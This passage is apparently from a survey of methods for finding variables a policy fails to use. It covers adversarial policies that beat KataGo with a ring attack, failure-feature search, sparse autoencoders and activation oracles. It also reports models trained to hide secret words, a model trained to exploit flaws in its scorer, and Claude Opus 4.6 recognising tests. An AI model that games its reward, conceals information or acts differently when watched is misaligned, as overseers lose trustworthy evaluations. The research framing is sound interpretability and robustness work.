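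They present this as a way to see whether a model has learned a concept without training a probe for it. The comparison fits what they knew about the problems, but they could connect the gap between predicted and actual performance to mathematical logic only because they already knew how the two sets of problems differed. The calculation also attributes the entire gap to omitted variables, including any part that comes from poor estimation. For one of the word lists, the estimate of an average of squares came out strongly negative, even though such an average can't be negative.

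## Finding missing variables that nobody has named

An evaluator has to name a variable before editing it in the input, training a probe for it or adding it to a predictor of the return. A few tests work without a name, but they don't identify the missing variable. A crash in closed loop shows only that something is wrong with a driving policy, and the permutation test by Alur and colleagues can show only that an expert knew something the learner didn't. To find candidates, an evaluator can train an opponent to make the policy fail, look for features that the policy's failed episodes share, or list the concepts that the policy's activations contain. The evaluator can then confirm or reject a candidate by changing it in the input or probing for it.

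### An opponent trained against KataGo

The best-known trained opponent comes from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that the opponent can't capture is alive, and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive, which are dead and which need another move.

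*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of its chance of winning. The program refines these by searching possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

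The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. A random network would almost always lose to the full-strength program, so training began against an early version of KataGo and moved on to later versions, then to versions with more search.

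The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by luring it into passing when a pass would end the game in a loss. The researchers then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing no longer affected the result, and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo misses many opportunities to save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

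This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. In tests of 50 games each, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. At that last setting, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins are evidence of a specific gap in KataGo rather than of greater general skill at Go.

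The adversary produced only won games, so a person had to work out what they had in common. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On an online server, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert had identified whether a group loops back on itself as a candidate variable that people could describe and test.

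### Repairs that stopped only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

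In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each. The first was KataGo's own continued practice from ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it needs many layers to connect the two sides of a large ring. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly.

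| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker from outside the arms race beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. The successful attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, with different stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a defender trained on one kind of ring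 often could not defend against another.

The search also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker led the December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped the network from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, but won less often when the network searched more.

### What the network represents about rings

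Tseng and colleagues observed that Go programs misjudge rings and make losing moves as a result, and concluded that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it was about to lose, often until one move before the capture. The ring is visible on the board, so the variable is observed. But we can't tell from lost games whether the network fails to encode the ring or encodes it and evaluates it wrongly.

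Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the same channels. So the network does distinguish a ring from a broken ring, at least in this pair, and the claim that it has no representation of rings is probably too strong. However, the difference at layer 26 could be the mistaken judgement itself rather than a usable signal that the group is a ring.

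KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates groups with a local rule that fails on large ones. For example, the rule might follow a group from stone to stone and add up the liberties. This path ends on an ordinary group, but on a ring it returns to its starting point, and the rule counts the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and its attacker has 10. The ring will run out of liberties first, but a double count of 16 makes it look safe. If this is right, the decision-relevant variable is whether the group is alive, and the local count is a proxy that works until the group closes into a ring.

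The vision transformer's defeats show that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network, though a transformer could learn a similar counting rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits it.

Later work casts some doubt on self-play as the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. Each played 720 games against the original adversary from 24 positions where a ring had already formed. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The convolutional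 network still had the weakness, perhaps because rings are rare in human games too.

The mixed network improved, but it still made large errors on the rings. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for white to 1 for black. On the rings, the average squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, which is no better than the error of 1 that a network would get by answering 0 for every point. The mixed network may have judged most rings correctly and been confidently wrong about the rest. It also faced only the original adversary. KataGo's later networks passed that test, but new adversaries then beat them.

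Once someone has named a variable, engineers can compute it and give it to the network as an input. KataGo already receives an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. Go networks also judge ladders badly. Ju and colleagues trained a small output on frozen activations to predict whether a group would escape from a ladder, and it was right 59.15% of the time using the convolutional network's activations and 80.01% using the mixed network's.

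### Features that failed episodes share

A robot searching a house for an alarm clock leaves a record of successes and failures. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, used a language model to propose explanations for such failures, then tested them on data. Their method, WEDGE, starts by running a policy on many search tasks in simulated houses. It describes each episode with a fixed list of measurements, such as the number of rooms, the length of the shortest path, and how far along that path the target first becomes visible.

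The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives 15 successful and 15 failed episodes and proposes features that might predict failure. It writes each one as a short program that calculates a number from the measurements. One proposal was the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest path that the agent has to walk before the target comes into view. Each feature then has to pass four checks on the full set of episodes:

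| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The program gives a value for at least 95% of episodes, and the value varies |
| Redundancy | Its rank correlation with every feature already kept is below 0.85 |
| Predictiveness | Success differs by at least 10 percentage points between the thirds of episodes with the lowest and highest values (p < 0.05) |
| Added value | Adding it to the features already kept raises the cross-validated AUROC of a predictor of success by at least 0.01 |

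In the second part of the predictiveness check, the researchers set the boundaries between thirds using 70% of the episodes, and the gap in the other 30% has to be at least 5 points in the same direction as the first gap. This guards against unstable features, but the test isn't fully independent, because those episodes also counted towards the first gap. If a feature fails any check, the language model gets a new sample of episodes and tries again. The search took about ten language model calls per policy.

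Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three agents. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, the strongest feature was target visibility, the share of standing positions in the target's room from which the agent can see the target. Success differed by 28.5 points between low and high visibility. The strongest feature for Uni-NaVid, a navigation policy trained in other buildings, was the blind-path ratio, with a gap of 37.3 points, followed by the number of rooms on the route, with a gap of 34.8 points. The blind-path ratio was also the strongest feature for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, with a gap of 37.6 points.

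These gaps do not show that the policies miss a variable, because even an optimal agent with a limited number of steps will find fewer objects if they are out of sight for most of the route. The agent also can't know the blind-path ratio when it sets out. The feature describes where the policy fails, and an evaluator still has to work out what information would have helped, such as a memory of the rooms the agent has already searched. Running a better agent on the same episodes would help separate a variable the policy misses from a hard task. The difference between the agents' strongest features is some evidence that the method detects more than general difficulty.

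Training on the diagnosed weakness provides another check. The researchers built new episodes in which the strongest feature had values associated with failure. They ran the policy five times on each and kept the episodes where it succeeded two or three times. The two trained policies then learned from these episodes, and Gemini received a successful example in its prompt. For comparison, they gave each agent the same amount of material from random episodes or from hard episodes chosen without the feature.

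| Agent | Success before | After random episodes | After hard episodes | After episodes matched to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the simulator | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% |

The first policy's lead of 3 points over training on hard episodes is larger than chance would usually produce in a test of 1,550 episodes. The other two policies' leads of 1.4 and 1.9 points could easily be due to chance, since their tests had only 655 and 300 episodes. The improvements tended to occur where the diagnosis predicted. Gemini's success rose by 7 points on long blind paths and hardly at all on short ones, and the first policy improved most on small targets such as bowls and alarm clocks. When the researchers repeated the diagnosis, Gemini's strongest feature had changed to how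 small the target's room was relative to the rest of the house.

The checks exclude rare variables. Suppose a policy fails whenever a certain variable is present and succeeds otherwise. If the variable is present in 1% of episodes and all of these fall in the highest third, they make up 3% of that third, so the gap in success is only 3 points. To reach the 10-point threshold, the variable would have to be present in at least 3.3% of episodes. A pedestrian who appears in 0.1% of drives would fall far short. Comparing the lowest third with the highest also misses a feature that causes failures only at middle values.

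The list of measurements is a stricter limit, because the language model can combine measurements in new ways but can't use anything that isn't on the list. The list covers the layout of the house, the target, the path and the agent's movements, but not lighting or surface texture. If a policy failed to recognise objects in dim rooms, the language model might propose room size or distance from a door as the missing variable, but it couldn't propose lighting.

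### Listing what the activations contain

A third approach starts inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For a list of activations x, it calculates

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,d_i$$

Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, zᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. The dictionary can have far more features than x has numbers, but only a few of the strengths may differ from zero on any one input. One common way to achieve this is to train the autoencoder to minimise

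$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where a larger λ forces more of the strengths to zero. Training doesn't need labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that most activate a feature and gives it a name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list examples from dictionaries trained on text, including protests, the Byzantine Empire and symptoms of meningitis.

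An evaluator could train such a dictionary on a driving policy and read through the names of its features. If the dictionary had features for crossings, lane markings and traffic lights but none for pedestrians, this would be weak evidence that the policy doesn't encode pedestrians, because dictionaries leave out much of what a network encodes.

#### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect several measurements of what is left over. Dictionaries trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% remained unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, researchers fitted the unexplained share to the size of the dictionary M:

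$$\text{share unexplained}=0.186+2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,000 features and 22% for one with a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary, although this floor is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes. Another study traced how information flowed from input to output in an 18-layer model. Even with a dictionary of ten million features, 39% of the influence passed through the unexplained remainder.

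The formula comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which also tried to predict the remainder, meaning the dictionary's error, from the original activations with a linear function. This function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, so a large part of what the dictionaries miss is in directions that a linear probe could read. Larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same passages of text as smaller ones. With the number of active features held fixed, the part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict stayed about the same in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, so size alone may not remove it.

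The model also uses some of what the dictionaries omit. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text worse, and both parts of the error contributed to this decline in proportion to their size.

#### Present in the network but absent from the dictionary

Board games allow a direct comparison because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves. The best single features identified properties of the board with an average score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. An evaluator who relied on the dictionary would have concluded that the network did not represent many properties that a probe could read almost perfectly. Combining several features raised the dictionary's score to 0.85 on a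 related test, so part of the problem is that a property can be spread across several features. In GPT-2, an early language model, at least ten features together recorded one yes-or-no fact about the position of a name.

Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, recount that a large dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for the city's coffee shops or street intersections. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with about a billion features. Muhamed and colleagues retrained a general dictionary on text from one field, which they collected by searching for passages similar to a small sample. A dictionary retrained on physics texts had features for many more of the rare terms. This method requires someone to choose the field, so they need at least a rough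 idea of what is missing.

A variable can also account for very little of the variance and still control the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a language model's activations for a concept into a small part, chosen for its influence on the model's words, and a remainder. The small part made up 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Losing a part that small adds little to an autoencoder's squared error, so training to reduce that error does little to preserve it, though the experiment didn't test whether dictionaries lose it.

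A convincing name is not good evidence that a feature is real. Researchers compared fully trained dictionaries with restricted ones, in which they froze part of the autoencoder at random values or kept the directions close to random ones. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when a feature would be active almost as well for the restricted dictionaries as for the fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). In a test on artificial data, dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

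### Discovering concepts and testing them

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or changing known ones. Most of the disappointing results for dictionaries involve known concepts. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers did no better with dictionary features than with the activations themselves. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model worked better than using a dictionary, both for detecting a concept and for getting a model to write about it. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave dictionaries a lower priority.

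Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts a classifier that uses it at a disadvantage. A probe trained on the activations is therefore the better choice for anyone who can already name the pedestrian.

Someone who doesn't know what to look for can't use a probe, but can search the thousands of candidates in a dictionary. The successful applications use dictionaries this way. In one, researchers looked for the features that best predicted how many people clicked on a news headline, and got a list of concepts without specifying any beforehand. Peng and colleagues suggest using the same method to find spurious correlations in predictive models, which would amount to a search for proxies.

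The argument is convincing for concepts that a network encodes, but the network may not encode a missing variable at all. A list of a policy's features can't include what the policy never encoded, so the evaluator needs a second list for comparison. The evaluator could take the dictionary from a more capable network, run that network on the same driving scenes, and look for features that predict the policy's mistakes. This proposal goes beyond the studies described here, but it would use the headline method, with failures in place of clicks. It would also remove the fixed list of measurements that limits WEDGE, although the second network would fail to encode some variables too.

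### What each search would never find

| Search | What it needs | Variables it would never find |
|---|---|---|
| Trained opponent | A game or simulator, and a measure of failure | Those the simulator omits, and those that no available move can turn into a failure |
| Features of failed episodes | A record of measurements and outcomes | Those that the measurements don't reflect, and those that never varied or always agreed with a proxy |
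| Sparse autoencoder on the policy | The policy's activations | Those the policy never observed or encoded |

A trained opponent has an advantage when the missing variable is rare, such as a pedestrian who appears in 0.1% of drives. The WEDGE checks would reject a feature that rare, and a dictionary might have too few examples to learn it. An opponent that can place pedestrians in a simulated street can create the dangerous situation as often as needed.

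An opponent rewarded only for causing collisions would find nothing wrong with the blind car that brakes in every frame. It would expose the missing variable only if it were also rewarded for causing needless braking. A record of journeys could also reveal the variable if it included whether the road was clear, since the car would do badly on exactly the journeys where it was.

If a car has no microphone, a dictionary of its activations will never include the sound of a horn. An opponent could exploit this gap only in a simulator where horns carry information, and the failure search would need a log that recorded horns. Without such a simulator or log, comparing the car with human drivers is the better choice.

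The reverse problem arises when a policy encodes pedestrians but doesn't brake for them. A good dictionary would then include a pedestrian feature, so an evaluator looking only for missing features would not find the fault. The evaluator would also have to change the strength of each feature in turn and check whether the car's action changes when it should.

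## Which tests scale to large models

Changing every feature of a large network in turn takes at least one run per change, and a dictionary can hold millions of features. Other tests take fewer runs but need more labels, or access that only the developer has. Several of the large-model examples in the table below come from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude models. The example for probes, from *current activation oracles are hard to use*, is a probe trained to detect whether a user's stated preference had swayed the answers of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

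| Test | Access | Labels | Computation | Variables at once | Example on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Outputs | Best action for each version | Two runs per pair | One per set of pairs | Claude Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Comparing with an expert | Outputs and the expert's decisions | Outcomes | Very little | All together, unnamed | Chest X-ray classifier (Shah and colleagues) |
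| Scores on new tasks | Outputs, sometimes fine-tuning | Right answers | Many runs per task | One distinction per pair of situations | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Vafa and colleagues) |
| Retraining without a variable | Training data and retraining | Expert actions or rewards | A training run | One, or many subsets if training masks variables at random | Robot policy (*LangForce*) |
| Probing | Activations | The variable's value in each example | One run per example and a small fit | As many as have labels | Qwen3-32B (*current activation oracles are hard to use*) |
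| Editing activations | Activations, with the ability to change them | Matched pairs or a probe's direction | One run per edit | One per edit | Claude Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Bounding omitted-variable bias | Logged actions and outcomes, a representation | Outcomes | Two fitted models | All together, unnamed | GPT-4.1 (Lin and colleagues) |
| Training an opponent | Unlimited queries | A measure of failure | A second training run | All together, unnamed | KataGo (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) |
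| Searching failed episodes | Outputs and measurements | Success or failure | Hundreds or thousands of episodes | Everything in the measurements | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | None until someone names the features | Training a dictionary | Thousands or millions | Claude Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Explaining activations in words | Activations and a copy of the model to fine-tune | Questions and answers, or none | About 500 output tokens per activation | Whatever the explanation mentions | Claude Mythos Preview (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |

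Developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so we can't rank those models in the last column. Unpublished audits may also have gone further than the published ones. An outside evaluator of a closed model usually sees only its outputs, and so can't probe or edit its activations. Even a large model's developer can't afford to retrain it a thousand times, leaving out a different variable each time.

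### The cost of a thousand variables

Testing a thousand candidate variables with 500 pairs of inputs each takes a million runs of the policy, two per pair. If all the variables can share the same 500 unedited inputs, the policy runs on those only once, and the total falls to 500,500.

A million runs of a language model are affordable. At 2,000 tokens per run, they use two billion tokens, which cost $2,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. A million one-minute trials on a physical robot arm would take 694 days without a break. Closed-loop tests in a simulator fall between the two, because the network has to run at every step of every trial.

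A probe needs one run per example, and the same stored activations can serve every variable. For 500,000 examples, a layer 8,192 numbers wide and two bytes per number, the storage is

$$500{,}000\times8{,}192\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx8.2\ \text{GB per layer}$$

An 80-layer network would need about 655 GB of storage. These figures assume one token per example. Storing a thousand tokens per example would take 8.2 TB for a single layer. Fitting a linear probe with 8,193 parameters takes very little compute. Labeling is the larger burden, since a thousand variables on 500,000 examples require 500 million labels.

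Probes take little compute, but running them first and changing the input only for variables they fail to find would miss every variable that the policy encodes but doesn't use. When runs also take little compute, it is better to change the input for all the candidates and then use probes to find where the policy loses the ones it ignores.

### False alarms among many tests

Testing a thousand variables at the usual 5% level gives about 50 false alarms even if the policy misses none of them. If the policy misses 20 of the variables and the test detects 80% of real gaps, the test flags about 16 of those 20 and about 49 of the other 980. About three quarters of the 65 flagged variables are then false alarms.

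The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a variable needs a p-value below 0.00005, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no gap. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes the test less sensitive. In the detection-limit formula for probes, 1.96 becomes 4.06, so the smallest detectable effect grows by 75%. Detecting an effect as small as before would take about three times as many examples.

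False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged variables. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator chooses a tolerable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The evaluator then flags the k variables with the smallest p-values. With a thousand tests and q = 10%, the limit is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the next, and 0.0018 for the 18th. If the 18th is 0.0015 and no larger p-value is within its own limit, the evaluator flags 18 variables and can expect at most about two false alarms. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. For any other correlation, the evaluator can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, which is about 7.5.

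Another option is to retest the flagged variables on new pairs. For the 65 variables above, this takes 65,000 runs and leaves about 13 real gaps and two or three false alarms.

With probes, a lucky result has the opposite effect, because it makes a missing variable look encoded and so hides a gap.

### Language models that write the tests

Writing half a million input pairs by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use language models to write them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model, proposes changes to the prompt that might explain it, and measures their effects. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range.

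The measurements are needed because many plausible proposals are wrong. *Would this change your answer?* turns the results into true and false claims about what affects the model. A claim is true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Every false claim comes from an idea the investigator had thought promising enough to test.

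Asking a model which variables it uses is unreliable. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, an early study that included GPT-4, used language models to write altered versions of a question and checked whether a model's explanation of its original answer predicted its answers to the altered versions. The explanations had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise.

Language models also make mistakes when they write matched texts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to write accurate descriptions of conversations and then false versions that changed one or two details. When the same model checked the descriptions, it rejected 66 of 400 because the conversation didn't support them. Denamganaï wanted eight false versions in each of 668 sets, but 76 sets were still empty after three attempts. Many of the rejected versions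 were duplicates, changed nothing, or rewrote the whole description.

When the checking model compared two accurate descriptions, it tended to choose whichever came first, and it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. Denamganaï therefore kept a false version only if the checking model rejected it in both orders. Larger models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an evaluator still has to measure how many.

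Labelling can be much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a text referred to being tested, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts. But even 97% accuracy is too low for a rare variable. Suppose pedestrians appear in 0.1% of 500,000 frames, and a labeller is right on 97% of the frames with pedestrians and 97% of those without. It would find 485 of the 500 frames with pedestrians but also mislabel about 14,985 empty frames, so only 3% of its "pedestrian" labels would be correct. Someone would have to check all the positive labels before training a probe on them.

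### Models that explain activations in words

Some researchers replace the probe with a language model that reads activations and describes them, so an evaluator doesn't need labels for each variable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an early method called LatentQA. One language model writes prompts that give a target model an attribute, such as a goal or a persona, and also writes questions and answers about that attribute. Another model, the decoder, learns to answer the questions from the target's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) broadened the decoder's training so that it could answer any question about the activations.

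A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no questions. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and another turns the text back into an estimate ĥ(z). Training reduces the average reconstruction error

$$\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

For the Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These explanations can suggest a variable that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then suspected faulty training data, and found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with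 answers in the original language.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that explanations of a model's activations can also contain information that the model can't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's age group, native language or historical period from explanations of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so reading activations adds less when a strong model can read the input.

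#### Information that the explanations miss

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports the most relevant test for missing variables. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They gave an activation oracle the activations at 54 neutral phrases that could appear in the reasoning about either version. The oracle never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. In 53 of the 54 cases, it gave the same verdict for both versions. This is weak evidence about the oracle's ability to read activations, because the activations at those phrases may not have encoded the missing fact.

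Denamganaï ran a test with better evidence that the information was present. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. The hint sometimes changed the answer and sometimes matched the one the model would have given anyway. Linear probes distinguished these cases with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87, but none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

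The probes may have partly detected whether a hint was wrong, rather than whether it changed the answer, because every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option. On a set of questions where every hint was wrong, Qwen's probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, with a wide confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.96. Methods that used the explanations to judge whether the hint had changed the answer closed at most 8% of the gap between their baseline and a perfect score. Some of these gains were statistically significant, but Denamganaï didn't correct for the number of tests.

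Training can also make an oracle fail to report information it encodes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a version with a different secret word named it in 71%, and those trained on a version with the same word named it in only 35%. Probes could still find the word in these oracles' own activations, so the oracles encoded it without using it in their answers.

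The result also depends on which token is explained. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations of twelve models with secret words named the word at only 14 to 27% of token positions. An evaluator who read one explanation from each model would usually miss the word.

#### Information that the explanations invent

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on activations from Llama-3.1-8B after it processed one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The paper's own method, AVPO, reconstructs the text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction.

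| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct key finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 2% |
| AVPO | 3% | 10% | 12% |

The scores for correct names could be low because Llama's activation at the last token doesn't contain the patient's name. An invented name, however, is always the method's error. AVPO mostly avoids inventing names by leaving the name out, which is safer but doesn't show whether Llama encoded it.

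Natural language autoencoders also make false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate substantial, and more training didn't reduce it. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred across several tokens was more likely to be true. Some words are unreliable even as themes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations for versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose secret word wasn't "book" still mentioned "book" 40% of the time.

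Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the first model always swaps the words "crossing" and "pedestrian", and the second model swaps them back. The reconstruction is exactly as good as it would be without the swap, but the text misleads anyone who reads it. Denamganaï proves this for any consistent relabelling, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also studies explanations that pass the reconstruction test but whose stated content is false.

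#### Fewer errors at a price

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes the oracles' limitations as apparently fixable, and newer versions make fewer errors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions, used activations from several layers and injected them more strongly. The oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They also found that some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one task, an oracle was right 50% of the time, but its relative preference for "yes" over "no" had an AUROC of 0.83, so scoring only its yes/no answers would have missed most of what it could detect.

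Filtering reduces false claims but increases misses. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers about a secret word and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases, so the oracle answered correctly in about 18% of all cases. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar trade-off when they penalised false claims throughout training, which made the explanations vaguer. A short penalty phase at the end of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

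Generating the explanations also takes a lot of computation. At about 500 tokens each, explaining one activation for each of 500,000 examples takes 250 million tokens. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed to read long transcripts by averaging activations over up to 256 tokens. Averaging helped reveal a made-up fact that the model represented across several tokens, as long as the window was no wider than the fact. However, it diluted the signal from a secret word that was clearest at one position.

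With error rates this high, a variable's absence from an explanation is weak evidence that the network doesn't encode it. The explanations are more useful for finding candidate variables, which the evaluator can then test by changing the input. Even for this purpose, they may be no better than reading the transcript. When Karvonen and colleagues gave agents tools that read activations, the agents predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only the transcript.

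### What more computing does not buy

More computing power allows more test runs, but someone still has to decide which variables should matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained invented documents about those flaws, did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The second group had access to the same documents but mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected to find the cause there.

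The evaluator also has to know the best action. In a game, a longer search often finds it, but KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even with a very long search. In driving, a simulator can predict whether the car will hit a pedestrian, but it can't determine how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one collision. Whether a variable matters can depend on that judgement, as it did for the radiologists' readings.

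The remaining difficulty is making realistic edits. The researchers who tested the oracle on Qwen3-32B also planted a different mistake earlier in the model's reasoning to try to change why it reconsidered. Many of these edits stopped the model from reconsidering or made it reconsider for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases. Better language models can write more convincing edits, but an evaluator still has to check that only the intended variable changed. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the test.
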